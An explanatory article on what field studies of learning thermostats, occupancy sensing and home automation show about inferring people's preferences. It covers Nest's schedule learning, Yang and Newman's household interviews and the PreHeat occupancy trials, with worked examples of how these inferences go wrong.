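# What field studies of learning thermostats and home automation show about inferring what people want

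## What these devices infer, and how a wrong inference shows

A learning thermostat records when people at home turn the temperature up or down and whether anyone is moving about, then uses those records to choose a temperature for each part of the day. Some lighting systems and smart-home automations work the same way. These devices save people from having to specify what they want, but they also get it wrong. Researchers have studied them in houses, offices and student residences to see how often this happens and what people do about it.

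### From the dial to the learning thermostat

With a manual thermostat, a person picks a target temperature, called the setpoint, and the thermostat switches the furnace or air conditioner on and off to stay near it. In *How people use thermostats in homes*, Peffer, Pritoni and colleagues (2011) break the device into a temperature sensor, a switch, a feedback loop between the two, and some means for a person to read and change the setpoint. The loop typically lets the temperature drift about 1°F either way so that the equipment does not start and stop constantly.

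A programmable thermostat adds a clock and a memory so that it can follow a schedule, a list of setpoints by time and day. The schedule normally includes a setback, a setpoint that uses less energy while people are away or asleep. People can interrupt the schedule with an override, which replaces the scheduled setpoint for a while, usually until the next scheduled change, or with a hold, which keeps the new setpoint until someone cancels it. During a hold, the thermostat works like a manual one. Honeywell made a clock-driven model as early as 1906, but building codes drove adoption after the 1973 oil crisis. California required setback thermostats in new homes from 1978, and many other regions followed.

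Connected thermostats, which appeared around 2011, link to the internet, so owners can change the setpoint from a phone and software on the manufacturer's servers can change it too. Learning thermostats are mostly connected models whose software adapts the settings to the household. The best known, the Nest Learning Thermostat, turns its owner's adjustments into a weekly schedule. Many also use occupancy sensing, which uses motion, phone location or other signals to infer whether anyone is home.

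Adaptive lighting uses similar methods to adjust lamps, and sometimes motorised blinds, based on daylight, the time of day, people's presence or their past choices. A routine is an automation that runs when a trigger occurs. For example, it might switch off the lights when the last person leaves. People set up many routines themselves, and some voice assistants also suggest or run them based on a household's habits.

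In February 2026, 11% of US adults reported having a thermostat that uses AI, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey. The question gave learning heating and cooling patterns as an example of this use. Connected thermostats are a wider category, and Meier, Daken and Rainer (2022), in *Long-term trends in connected thermostat performance*, put them in about 30% of US and Canadian homes. Such survey figures are uncertain because many people do not know what kind of thermostat they have. Peffer and colleagues report that when a US government survey added a clarifying phrase to its question about programmable thermostats, the number of households reporting one fell from 44.9 million in 1997 to 25.1 million in 2001. The nearest current figure for lighting is from the US Energy Information Administration's 2024 household survey,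 in which about one home in ten used a smart speaker to control lights and about one in sixteen used one to control temperature.

### Programmable thermostats that nobody programmed

Demand for learning thermostats grew out of disappointment with programmable ones. ENERGY STAR, the US government's label for efficient products, began covering programmable thermostats in 1995 and suggested that they could save a homeowner about $180 a year. Simulations from the 1970s had indicated that each degree Fahrenheit a thermostat is turned down for eight hours a night cuts gas use by roughly 1%. But a programmable thermostat saves energy this way only if somebody programs it to turn the heat down, and a great many people did not.

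The manufacturer Carrier checked 35,471 of its thermostats remotely and found 53% of them in hold. *How People Actually Use Thermostats* (Meier, Aragon and colleagues, 2010) compared what people said with what their thermostats displayed. For the study, a weatherisation organisation questioned 20 low-income families in Wisconsin and photographed their thermostats. 85% of the families said they used the programming features, but the photographs showed only 30% of the thermostats running a program. Another 45% were in hold, and 10% were manual models, which can't be programmed. A sample of 20 families is weak evidence about the whole country, but Pritoni, Meier and colleagues found similar results when they later paid online respondents to upload pictures of their thermostats. About 40% of owners of programmable models did not use the programming, and 33% had it overridden.

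Poor design caused part of the trouble. When Meier and Aragon's team asked six people to set a push-button model, four could not open the cover over the programming buttons without help. In a related study, *Usability of Residential Thermostats*, about 20% of the thermostats photographed displayed the wrong time, so even a sensible schedule would have run at the wrong hours. But some people had good reason to leave their thermostats in hold, because their hours were too irregular for a schedule or someone was always home. Peffer and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of US homes had somebody in all day, so a daytime setback would have served no purpose there.

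The US Environmental Protection Agency, which ran the ENERGY STAR label, also reviewed five field studies and found no significant savings in homes with programmable thermostats. People who had turned the heat down by hand kept doing so with the new device, and the others did not start. ENERGY STAR stopped certifying programmable thermostats on December 31, 2009, having concluded that "only the behavior saves, not the box". *Destined to Disappoint* (Malinick, Wilairat and colleagues, 2012) found the same pattern among 180 small businesses that had received free programmable thermostats from their utility. Of these businesses, 64% had already been setting back their old thermostats by hand. Only 27% had moved from a constant temperature to a programmed setback, the change the utility had assumed everyone would make when it estimated savings.

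A thermostat that writes its own schedule saves people the work of programming it. It helps much less in a household that already turned the heat down every night. Where people like constant warmth, it can save energy only by choosing a temperature they did not choose. Learning thermostats therefore raise an old question again: were people failing to get the settings they wanted, or did they want settings that used more energy? ENERGY STAR began certifying thermostats again in 2017, for connected models only, and this time required vendors to submit performance data from customers' homes.

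### Signal, inference, action, correction

These devices all pick up a signal, infer something about the people in the room, act on the inference, and leave people to correct the result. Pritoni, Woolley and Modera (2016), in *Do occupancy-responsive learning thermostats save energy?*, studied a simple case, thermostats in every bedroom of three student residence halls in Davis, California. Each thermostat used an infrared motion detector and a light sensor to infer whether the room was empty, with extra logic to distinguish an empty room from a dark one where students were asleep. If it inferred that the room was empty, it relaxed the setpoint. It used what it had learned about the room to decide how far, so that the temperature could recover within an acceptable time when somebody came back. Students could correct the comfort setpoint, but only within a range that the facilities managers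 had fixed.

A motion-controlled office lamp follows the same steps. When it detects no movement, it infers that nobody is there and turns off. A person still at the desk then corrects it by waving an arm.

Errors can enter at the start, when a person's action does not mean what it appears to mean. Peffer and colleagues report that many people treat a thermostat as a valve and believe that a higher setting heats the house faster. Someone who comes home cold and turns the dial to 80°F may want to reach 70°F quickly, so software that stores 80°F as a preference could be wrong. The thermostat's position causes a similar problem. In most of the homes where Meier, Aragon and colleagues held interviews, the thermostat was badly placed, for instance on another floor or in the warmest or coolest room. A setpoint there is a poor guide to the temperature where people sit. People also make one-off changes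 that they do not want the device to learn from, such as during a party, when a child has a fever, or when grandparents visit for a week.

A wrong inference shows most plainly when someone overrides the device. People do this only if they notice the error, mind it enough to act, and know which button to press. Otherwise they might put on a sweater, and the device receives no correction. If the device wrongly infers that the home is empty, the person inside gets cold and may object. If it fails to detect that everyone has left, it heats an empty house with nobody there to override it, and the error appears only on the bill, if at all. People who tire of repeated mistakes may switch the learning off, which also ends their overrides of learned settings. Counting overrides can therefore miss errors. It can also overcount them, since a person who turns up the heat because guests have arrived is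 not correcting a bad guess about an ordinary evening.

### Four meanings of "want"

Judging an inference wrong requires some idea of the right answer, which is hard to determine. Suppose a woman programs her thermostat to 68°F in October to save money. On a freezing evening in January, she turns it up to 72°F and leaves it there until bedtime. The following week, she tells a survey-taker that she keeps the house at about 70°F. When the bill arrives, she regrets that evening's setting and decides that one hour at 72°F would have been enough.

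Her action in the moment points to 72°F. Economists call this a revealed preference, meaning one inferred from what a person does. The schedule she set in advance points to 68°F. Her survey answer, 70°F, is a stated preference. On reflection, she would endorse a short burst of warmth followed by a return to the schedule, but the thermostat has no record of that. Software will drift towards 72°F if it gives most weight to her latest action, and stay at 68°F if it gives most weight to her schedule. Collecting more of the same data cannot settle which of her wishes should count.

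Each has its merits. In January she acted on how cold she felt, which she could not have known in October. In October she planned with money in mind, which is easy to forget on a cold night. A schedule is weaker evidence if it is only the default, which applies when a person changes nothing. Her survey answer could include reasons that no sensor detects, but it relied on memory. Her view on reflection has the best claim to be what she really wants, but it comes late, and few people reflect on their thermostats at all.

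ENERGY STAR had to choose among these meanings when it began certifying connected thermostats. According to Meier, Daken and Rainer, its formula sets a home's preferred winter temperature at the 90th percentile of indoor temperatures on heating days, a level the home exceeds at most a tenth of the time. They acknowledge that the cut-off is arbitrary. If the woman in the example kept her house at 72°F for slightly more than a tenth of the hours on those days and at 68°F for the rest, the formula would give 72°F as her preferred temperature. The program estimates savings against a baseline with no setbacks, so it would count her usual 68°F as a sacrifice of comfort even though she had planned it.

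### What each kind of study can show

Device logs are the largest source of evidence. Since 2015 the thermostat company ecobee has let customers donate their records to researchers, and Meier, Rainer and colleagues analysed 8,575 of these homes in *What can connected thermostats tell us about American heating and cooling habits?* (2019). Every five minutes each thermostat records the setpoint, the actual temperature, the humidity, any motion, and how long the equipment ran. The logs include behaviour that people forget or never notice, but not the reason for a change. Averages can also mislead. These households lowered their heating by about 1°C at night on average, but some did not lower it at all and others lowered it much more. The donors were volunteers who probably had higher incomes and more technical skill than most Americans, although their houses were close to the national pattern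 in size and location.

Interviews can help explain why people use or ignore their thermostats. One person told the interviewers working with Meier, Aragon and colleagues, "I don't touch it because I don't understand it." From a log alone, that household would seem content. But people's accounts of their own settings can be badly wrong, as the Wisconsin photographs show. Diaries rely less on memory because people write things down as they happen, but they take effort, and Meier, Rainer and colleagues suggest that motion sensors may be more accurate for tracking when people are at home. Studies that question people and inspect the device in the same home can catch discrepancies that either method alone would miss.

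Researchers can't easily establish what a feature caused from logs or interviews. A household that buys a learning thermostat, for example, may already have been trying to save energy. A randomised trial deals with this by assigning the feature by chance, so that households with and without it are otherwise alike on average. Meier, Daken and Rainer note that such trials are scarce, partly because designs that recruit volunteers and then deny some of them the device are unpopular. Even if a trial shows that a feature cut gas use by 5%, researchers won't know whether the residents were glad of it unless they also ask them about comfort.

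In the Davis residence halls, Pritoni, Woolley and Modera switched the occupancy and learning features on and off in alternate weeks for 13 months, so that each building served as its own comparison. A standard energy model had predicted savings of 10–25% for cooling and 20–50% for heating. The measured savings during term were 0–9% for cooling and 5–8% for heating. Wrong guesses about occupancy do not seem to be the main reason for the gap, since the equipment in vacant rooms hardly ran, as intended. But the rooms seldom drifted as far as the setback temperature, even when empty for three days or more, and running the equipment less in an empty bedroom did not necessarily reduce the building's total energy use.

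## Turning temperature changes into a weekly schedule

Students set their preferred temperature on the Davis thermostats themselves. The first Nest Learning Thermostat, which went on sale in October 2011 for $249, was designed to do something harder, which was to learn its owner's preferences. Over about a week, it turned the owner's adjustments into a schedule, then kept revising it after further adjustments. Nest called this feature Auto-Schedule. Owners could edit the schedule by hand, or turn off the learning and use the device as an ordinary programmable thermostat.

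### How a turn of the dial becomes a setpoint

Nest did not publish its scheduling algorithm, but a patent it filed in September 2012, *Automated control-schedule acquisition within an intelligent controller* (Matsuoka, Lee and colleagues, 2014), describes one way to build the schedule. The thermostats Nest sold may have worked differently. In the patent, the thermostat starts with an almost empty schedule, for instance a single setpoint of 68°F at 8 a.m. if the owner asks for heating. Each night the software combines the day's dial turns with the existing schedule. It groups entries less than half an hour apart and reduces each group to one setpoint, normally with the time of the earliest entry and the temperature of the latest. If someone chooses 76°F at 7:30 a.m. and changes it to 72°F fifteen minutes later, the new schedule calls for 72°F at 7:30. A change typed into the schedule counts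 for more than a turn of the dial because the owner took more trouble over it. The software then copies the new setpoints to related days, such as from a Monday to the other weekdays, and removes any that fall too close together.

The software learns quickly at first and then more cautiously. In one version, the fast phase lasts until two days have passed and the household has changed settings in ten separate hours. After that, the software compares each day's result with earlier ones. If a result looks very different, the software can store it and wait for more days like it before acting. This caution is useful because, as Matsuoka and colleagues had seen, some adjustments show a lasting change in what people want and others respond to a passing event. The software separates the two largely by whether the adjustment recurs.

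Google, which now owns Nest, gives customers a simpler account in *How Nest thermostats learn*, which covers the third-generation Nest and earlier models. The thermostat stores every choice at first, but after about a week it learns only from a pattern of at least two similar changes. A change on Monday and Tuesday alters all five weekdays. The same change on two consecutive Mondays alters only Mondays. A change on Friday and Saturday alters all seven days, so adjustments made for weekend guests could affect the whole week. These are the current instructions, and the 2011 software may not have followed exactly the same rules.

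### Three evenings with a guest

An invented learner, much simpler than Nest's, shows how a learned schedule can start to go wrong. Suppose a household heats its home to 64°F from 6 p.m. to 10 p.m. every evening. A guest who feels the cold stays from Tuesday to Thursday, and at 6 p.m. each day someone turns the heat up to 68°F. The learner rewrites its schedule every Sunday night. It ignores a change that someone makes on only one day, but if people make the same change on two or more weekdays in a row, it copies the change to every weekday.

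| Evening | Week of the visit | Next week, with the guest's evenings included | Next week, with them left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 64°F | 68°F | 64°F |
| Tuesday | 68°F | 68°F | 64°F |
| Wednesday | 68°F | 68°F | 64°F |
| Thursday | 68°F | 68°F | 64°F |
| Friday | 64°F | 68°F | 64°F |
| Saturday and Sunday | 64°F | 64°F | 64°F |

The visit added 4°F for four hours on three evenings, or 48 degree-hours. The learned schedule adds 80 degree-hours the following week, after the guest has left. Undoing this takes more effort than causing it did. Unless the household edits the schedule by hand, it has to turn the heat down every weekday evening until the learner next rewrites the schedule. The learner applies the change only if the household turns the heat down on at least two consecutive days.

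The obvious repair is to make the learner slower, but that has a price. Suppose it moves its evening setpoint a fixed fraction *a* of the way towards whatever temperature people choose:

new setpoint = old setpoint + *a* × (chosen temperature − old setpoint)

If *a* is 0.5, the guest's three evenings raise the setpoint from 64°F to 66°F, then 67°F, then 67.5°F. If *a* is 0.1, the setpoint reaches only 65.1°F, and the visit does little harm. Now suppose that the household has had a baby and wants 68°F every evening from now on. The setpoint comes within half a degree of that in three evenings if *a* is 0.5, but takes twenty if *a* is 0.1. After three evenings the records for the guest and the baby are identical, so no value of *a* can be right for both, and telling them apart would require information about why somebody turned the dial.

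### Nineteen households with the first Nest

*Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) gives the fullest account of living with a schedule built this way. Between February and September 2012, Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 US households that had installed a Nest. Nearly all the interviews were by phone, and they lasted about 45 minutes each. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks, noting when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they felt about it. Once a week, these households uploaded pictures of the schedule the Nest had built, so the researchers could compare it with the diary and look for what had led to a change.

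The participants were fairly affluent early adopters, and many worked in software. Yang and Newman found them through email, social media and public posts about the Nest. Of the 19 main users, 18 were men. The researchers tried to recruit more women but had difficulty finding any who had started the purchase or considered themselves the main user. Eight of the ten diary households had owned the thermostat for less than three weeks, so the diaries mostly cover the fast phase of learning. We can't tell from this sample how common a problem was, and the participants were probably more patient and capable than later owners.

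Most of them liked the Nest, largely for its dial, screen and phone app. One woman had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than turn down the air conditioning. With the Nest she changed the temperature instead, so the software received a signal she would not have given with the old thermostat. The easier controls also produced less considered signals. One man kept an iPad by the bed so that he could "crank up the heat" if he woke up freezing.

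People had mixed opinions of the learning feature. One software designer in California said in February that his Nest worked well and seemed to understand what he found comfortable. By August he was thinking of uninstalling it. The family had turned the temperature down while his pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, was visiting, and the Nest learned the cooler setting. He described its assumption as "Okay, you're going to want to do this every day," and he could not find a way to correct it. He added that his family did not live by the clock, but the schedule could only store patterns based on the time of day.

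Another participant had the opposite complaint and called the Nest "arrogant". This person would set 75°F for the evening, expect it to stay there for at least that night, and find that the thermostat had changed it back. Yang and Newman could not see inside the software, so the cause is uncertain. The thermostat may have reached its next scheduled setpoint, as any programmable model would. Still, the guest example predicts both complaints. A family with a visitor will think a device reacts too quickly if it acts on a few inputs, while somebody who has just set a temperature will feel ignored if the device waits for a pattern.

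Yang and Newman report that more than half the participants thought the Nest remembered their settings "well enough". They name nine such people and eight who found that the learning did not work well, so the nine are just over half of those 17 but well under half of the 23 people interviewed. Many of the satisfied owners kept regular hours or steady temperatures, while people who adjusted the temperature to suit changing situations tended to have more trouble. Both groups had to correct the learned schedule by hand, so "well enough" describes the learning combined with the owners' corrections. The satisfied owners minded less because the app made corrections fairly easy, and most people left the learning on as long as it did not drastically change the settings they had entered.

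Owners often fixed their schedules by simplifying them. One man found that his Nest had made a schedule far more detailed than he needed, with frequent changes on some days, and another deleted a string of small adjustments. Several participants had expected the software to work out a sensible average, but it seemed to them to have recorded whatever they did. If the first Nest grouped nearby changes as the patent describes, its schedules were still too detailed for these owners.

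They had also expected a schedule that saved energy. Five participants said the Nest had merely copied their inputs, and the California designer thought it kept his house warm for longer than he would have by hand. In the example of the woman who turned up her heat in January, the Nest's approach would give most weight to her choice at that moment. Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), a white paper on a later version of the software, describes trials before the 2011 launch of a thermostat designed on the assumption that people wanted to save energy. It turned the heat down to temperatures they had never chosen, and they were unhappy with the result. When a trial thermostat started with a ready-made schedule, people tended to over-adjust it and ended up with a more wasteful schedule than if they had started with none. Nest therefore decided to start with a blank schedule and use only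 temperatures the customer had selected.

### Rationing the inputs

A few owners responded by being more selective about the adjustments they let the thermostat record. A software developer in Minnesota spent his first week with the Nest constantly adjusting it for fun, then found the schedule it had learned was "all over the map". He erased it and started again, changing the temperature no more than three times a day. He had decided that the Nest would memorise anything he did, so he made only the changes he wanted it to repeat.

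This was a sensible way to get a usable schedule, but it meant he was adjusting the dial partly to shape the future schedule, not just to be comfortable. A man who limits himself to three changes a day may leave the dial alone on an evening when he is cold because he doesn't want to disrupt what the thermostat is learning, and the log will look the same as if he had been comfortable. Software that treats his inputs only as reports of comfort will misinterpret them.

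The arrangement did not last either. He later deleted the temporary changes that the Nest had stored, and after that it seemed to stop learning. When he spoke to the researchers after nine months, he had entered everything on the schedule himself. He suspected that the Nest had stopped learning because of something he did, but he did not know what. Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule* may explain it, since it says that Auto-Schedule leaves manual changes to the schedule alone. If the first Nest followed a similar rule, the software could no longer adjust any setpoint he had corrected by hand.

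Others never worked out what they were supposed to teach the thermostat. One participant was unsure whether hourly adjustments would confuse the software, or how long it needed to detect a new habit. Another couldn't tell whether it had finished learning and concluded, "Doing the schedule manually seems to be the easier course."

Nest's own analysts also had to separate what people want from their reactions to what the device has already done. To find dial turns that reflected preferences, they used records from thermostats whose owners had disabled Auto-Schedule soon after installation. Nest Labs explained that other people's changes were partly reactions to the schedule the thermostat had learned. A household that turns the heat down from 72°F to 69°F may like 69°F, or may be correcting a 72°F setting it never wanted. However, people who turn the learning off early may differ from those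 who keep it, so these records may not represent all owners.

### Whether more sensors would help

Yang and Newman acknowledge that the schedule learner they studied, which ran on 2011 hardware, responded only to changes to the controls. It ignored humidity, outdoor temperature, sunshine, guests and how active people were, all of which a manufacturer could measure fairly easily. It also gave owners no convenient way to mark which of their inputs to remember. But they argue that better sensors and models would still leave a gap between what a device detects and what a person intends, because some behaviour is unpredictable, some preferences change, some routines are unstable, and some events are too rare to form a pattern.

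Their study did not test whether more sensors would close the gap, since nobody in it had a thermostat with more sensors. They would surely close some of it. A device that detected an unfamiliar phone on the home network could guess that a visitor had arrived and give less weight to that evening's temperature changes. But it could not tell from the phone whether the visitor was staying for the weekend or moving in, or whether the host had turned up the heat for the visitor or for herself. In the California house, the facts that mattered were that the daughter was pregnant, disliked the heat and would be leaving. The family knew all of this but had no way to tell the thermostat. More data would make wrong guesses rarer but would not remove the need to ask somebody.

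Later research broadly supports them. Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, reviewed 541 studies of how people live with heating systems. They conclude that the same override can reflect an error in the device's prediction, a wish to be in charge, a compromise within the household, care for a vulnerable person, or a schedule the household can't afford. Only the first is straightforwardly a reason to correct the prediction. A schedule that costs too much calls for generally lower setpoints, and care for a visitor calls for no lasting change. The review does not measure how often each reason occurs, so we can't tell from it how much of a thermostat's evidence is misleading.

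Yang and Newman proposed a remedy called exception flagging. The thermostat would keep learning from ordinary adjustments automatically, but people could flag unusual ones, and the software would leave those out when it built the schedule. In the example above, the host would flag three evenings, and the thermostat would stay at 64°F the following week. The researchers preferred this to a special training period or regular reviews of the device's decisions because they doubted that anyone would put up with either for a thermostat. Flagging takes effort only when something unusual happens, and it would be technically simple to build.

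Its weakness is that people may not know at the time that an action is exceptional. The host knows on Tuesday that her guest will leave on Thursday, but someone who turns up the heat on the first night of a cold spell does not know whether it will last two days or a month. Someone who has just started working late may not know whether this is a bad week or a new job. Even the host has to think about teaching the thermostat while she is looking after a guest. Exceptions are easier to recognise afterwards, but Yang and Newman could not say how or when a device should ask people to look back and label their actions. They left the idea as a proposal for others to develop and test. A boost button, which changes the temperature for a fixed time, avoids part of the problem by making the change temporary from the start.

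Designers of newer systems are still working on how to tell a one-time choice from a lasting change in preference. *AdaHome* (2026), a home assistant that runs small language models locally, allows for such exceptions. For example, a person who usually wants bright light when they ask it to make the room comfortable might want dim light once, then bright light again the next time. The assistant stores each action that the person confirms or corrects, and a consistent change in behaviour gradually shifts its later choices. Confirmation makes each record more reliable than a thermostat adjustment made without explanation. But confirming that dim light is right tonight doesn't show what the person will want tomorrow, so the assistant, like the thermostat, still has to wait for the choice to be repeated.

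### What Nest's schedule learning does now

Nest released its first major redesign of the feature in November 2014, partly to correct the opposite mistake of missing changes that people wanted it to learn. Nest Labs gives the example of someone who first liked 72°F at nine in the morning and a few weeks later began turning the dial to 69°F. The original software would have missed the change, but the new version moved the setpoint to 69°F. It used the customer's whole history of adjustments, along with room temperature, whether people were home, and the times when nobody touched the dial.

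Nest Labs tested the redesign for six weeks in late summer. It told all the participants that they were getting new software but gave it to only half of them. Those who got it made an average of 30.7 temperature adjustments, 8% fewer than the 33.3 in the other group. They edited their schedules 1.16 times, 31% less often than the other group's 1.69. In a survey afterwards, 46% of them preferred the new version, but so did 36% of the people who were still running the old one, which is a good reason not to rely on customers' impressions of an update. The company reported neither the number of participants nor a test of statistical significance. The difference in schedule edits is the more persuasive result, because owners had complained in 2012 about having to correct their schedules. However, the trial ran mostly in air-conditioning season and did not examine whether the software handled visitors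 any better.

The fourth-generation Nest replaces Auto-Schedule with Smart Schedule, which lets the owner decide how much the thermostat does on its own. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* lists three settings. On Automatic, the thermostat changes the schedule and notifies the owner of what it changed. On Suggestions, it proposes changes for the owner to accept or reject. On Off, it leaves the schedule alone. Anyone who adjusts the temperature sees a message that the thermostat is learning from the change, whereas owners of the first Nest often had to guess whether it was. Smart Schedule also uses phone location and motion to adjust the timing of sleep temperatures and to add energy-saving temperatures. An owner whose routine has changed can erase the learned preferences, and the thermostat will start learning again.

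In October 2012, as the first reports of trouble were coming in, Matsuoka, Astier and colleagues filed a patent application that already described a thermostat that asks whether it should adjust the schedule automatically (*Energy efficiency promoting schedule learning algorithms for intelligent thermostat*, 2016). If the owner says no, it asks whether to suggest changes each week instead.

Suggestions partly solve the problem that Yang and Newman left open, because the owner responds after the event. If the invented household's thermostat were on this setting, the host would already know that her guest had gone when she got a suggestion to heat the house to 68°F on weekday evenings. She could reject it once instead of turning the heat down for a week. Judging a proposed schedule is also easier than labelling each adjustment as she makes it. However, Google does not describe a way to mark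 a single adjustment as an exception. The closest option is to turn off learning during a visit. Google's *Disable learning for the temperature schedule* explains that the thermostat then keeps its existing schedule and ignores new adjustments, and the owner has to remember to turn learning back on.

Asking owners to approve schedule changes also brings back some of the work that a learning thermostat was supposed to remove. The 2012 participants checked their schedules eagerly at first and paid less attention once they had settled on one. An owner who has lost interest may not answer a notification about Tuesday evenings, so the thermostat could keep following the old schedule after the household's habits have changed.

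## Guessing whether anyone is at home

A schedule is wrong whenever people keep unusual hours. A thermostat that senses occupancy can instead turn the heating down automatically when everyone is out. But this relies on a guess, and when the guess is wrong, people at home may not find out until the house has become uncomfortable.

### From "nobody moved" to "nobody minds"

Many thermostats contain a passive infrared sensor, which responds when something warm moves across its field of view. It can't detect a person in another room and often misses one who is sitting still, so the software waits before changing the temperature. After about two hours without movement, the first Nest's Auto-Away feature switched to an energy-saving temperature that the owner could choose.

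Phones provide another signal. Gupta, Intille and Larson (2009), in *Adding GPS-Control to Traditional Thermostats*, tracked eight people's travel for 8–12 weeks and simulated a thermostat that let the house cool only as far as it could reheat during the journey home. They estimated savings of up to 7% for some households. A more recent monitoring kit, *NeedForHeat DataGear* (2025), counts the registered smartphones within Bluetooth range. Both methods locate phones rather than people. A visitor's unregistered phone isn't counted, and a phone left behind makes an empty home look occupied.

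A house can take hours to warm up, so people may be cold if the thermostat starts heating only when they return. Some systems therefore record when people come home, use those records to predict the next return, and start heating beforehand.

Suppose a thermostat in a hallway has detected no movement for two hours. Before turning the heat down, its software has to infer that nobody is at home, that nobody will be back before the house can warm up, and that nobody will mind the cold. If a woman is reading upstairs, the first inference is wrong. The last can be wrong even when everyone is out, because there may be a dog in the house. In *The Smart Thermostat*, Lu, Sookoor and colleagues (2010) designed a system that let an empty house cool to 10°C or warm to 40°C, but they acknowledged that homes with pets or plants would need different limits.

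### Two errors with different costs

The device can classify an occupied home as empty (a false absence), which reduces comfort, or classify an empty home as occupied (a missed absence), which wastes energy.

How much energy a setback saves depends on how long people are out. In *Why Occupancy-Responsive Adaptive Thermostats Do Not Always Save*, Woolley, Pritoni and colleagues (2014) simulated a setback in an air-conditioned room. The equipment used no energy while the room drifted up to the setback temperature, but cooling it again afterwards took nearly as much extra energy as the drift had saved. Most of the saving came from the hours in between, when the equipment only had to hold the setback temperature. If people return before the room reaches that temperature, the setback saves little, so failing to detect such a short absence wastes little energy.

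Their measurements in the Davis residence halls fit this explanation. The small savings came during term, when students often left for a few hours at a time. In summer, when most rooms stood empty for long periods, occupancy sensing cut cooling energy by 25–29%. This is a reason to wait before starting a setback. A two-hour delay loses almost no savings when someone goes to the shops, and the setback can still run for most of a working day.

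### How much a silent sensor proves

Suppose a home is empty during 30% of two-hour windows, and that the sensor stays silent in all of them. When someone is at home, the sensor fails to detect them in 10% of windows. Out of 100 windows, 30 are silent because the home is empty and 7 are silent although somebody is in. The probability that a silent sensor means an empty home is therefore:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.81

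Nearly one setback in five would fall on someone at home, even though the sensor detects people 90% of the time.

The result depends heavily on how often the home is empty. One house in a study described below was empty for only 11% of the day. With the same sensor, the probability that the house was empty when no one was detected would be 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.89 × 0.1), or about 55%, so almost half the setbacks would be mistakes. Occupancy sensing is least reliable in homes where somebody is usually in, which also have the least energy to save. Software can improve its guesses by using the day and time, since silence at 11 a.m. on a working day is better evidence of an empty home than silence on a Sunday evening.

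Whether 81% is good enough depends on how much people mind each error. In the first example, the thermostat makes 30 correct setbacks for every 7 wrong ones. Turning down the heat when the sensor detects nothing is therefore worthwhile only if chilling someone at home for two hours is less than about 4.3 times (30/7) as bad as heating an empty house for two hours. A household short of money might accept that trade-off and one with a new baby might not, but the sensor's readings don't show which kind of household it is in.

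### Auto-Away in 2012

Yang and Newman found both errors in their interviews and diaries. A software developer who lived alone in Arizona was working at home one afternoon when he noticed it getting warmer. The thermostat showed about 80°F. He set it back to 73°F and turned Auto-Away off, but he was not certain that this would solve the problem, so he walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him.

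A week later he discovered that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out, and he regretted disabling Auto-Away. He still left it off because it had once wrongly detected that he was out, leaving him uncomfortable for an afternoon, and he expected that to happen again. As a result, he wasted energy on days when the feature might have worked.

Four of the ten diary households wasted energy at least once because Auto-Away did not come on while they were out. Two months after installing the Nest, the participant who had called it "arrogant" found that Auto-Away had not worked for several days during the hottest week. The participant then set a schedule to stop the Nest cooling the house during the day, although occupancy sensing was supposed to make such schedules unnecessary. The diaries probably understate missed absences, since nobody was at home to notice them.

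In the first couple of weeks after one owner in Texas got his thermostat, Auto-Away came on while people were at home, and they pressed the thermostat to correct it. Later it came on less often than he wanted, and he suspected that they had trained it to stop by correcting it too often. Months afterwards, he decided instead that the thermostat was in a poor position for detecting movement. He could fix the first problem by correcting it less and the second by moving the thermostat, but he had no way to check which explanation was right.

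### Predicting when people will return

More sensors and a record of past days should reduce both errors. Lu and colleagues put motion sensors in the rooms of eight homes and contact sensors on the doors, and recorded each home for one to two weeks. Every five minutes, their software used the time of day, how many times the sensors had fired, and in which rooms, to estimate whether the residents were away, active or asleep. It also considered how often households move from one state to another, so it could count a door opening followed by no sensor activity as a departure without a long wait.

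The software labelled 88% of states correctly. A simple rule that treated five minutes without movement as inactivity got 78% right. With longer waits, up to two hours, the rule labelled fewer active households as inactive but more inactive households as active.

Lu and colleagues fed the sensor records into a computer model of one house rather than controlling anyone's heating. The model predicted that their system would save 28% of energy compared with a constant temperature, against 6.8% for the simple rule. In four of the eight homes, where people were in for most of the day, the simple rule used more energy than a constant temperature because it kept letting the house cool and then reheating it quickly with an inefficient backup heater. These frequent setbacks also made the homes less comfortable. The researchers calculated miss time, the minutes when someone is at home but the temperature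 is more than 1°C from the setpoint. It averaged 48 minutes a day with their system and 60 with the simple rule. Nobody lived with either system, so no residents could report whether 48 minutes was tolerable.

*PreHeat* (Scott, Brush and colleagues, 2011) went further and controlled the heating in five family homes, three near Seattle and two in Cambridge, England, from January to April 2011. The system divided each day into 15-minute blocks and marked each one as occupied or empty. To predict at 3 p.m. whether anyone would be home at 4:30, for example, it compared the day so far with past days and picked the five most similar. If somebody had been home at 4:30 on three of those five days, it put the probability at 60%. When the probability was above 50%, the system predicted that someone would be home and started heating in time.

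The researchers alternated daily between this system and an ordinary schedule that the household had checked, for an average of 61 days per home. The table compares the predictive days with the scheduled days. The UK systems heated each room separately, while the US ones heated the whole house.

| Home | Share of day occupied | Reduction in miss time | Gas saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 1 | 89% | 88% | −5% |
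| US 2 | 69% | 84% | −1% |
| US 3 | 67% | 92% | 2% |
| UK 1 | 73% | 38% | 18% |
| UK 2 | 68% | 60% | 8% |

The US families got warmer homes for about the same amount of gas. A threshold above 50% would have saved more gas but left people cold more often, so choosing a threshold means deciding how the household weighs gas savings against warmth. Prediction mattered because people often came back to a house that would otherwise have been cold. After absences of more than an hour, the system needed to heat in advance 45% of the time, and the space was still warm enough 36% of the time.

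In the median household, the system correctly predicted whether someone would be home 90 minutes later about 80% of the time. US 1 had the highest accuracy, 86%, but that figure is misleading because somebody was nearly always home, so predicting "occupied" was usually right. When the house was going to be empty, the system still predicted "occupied" 93% of the time.

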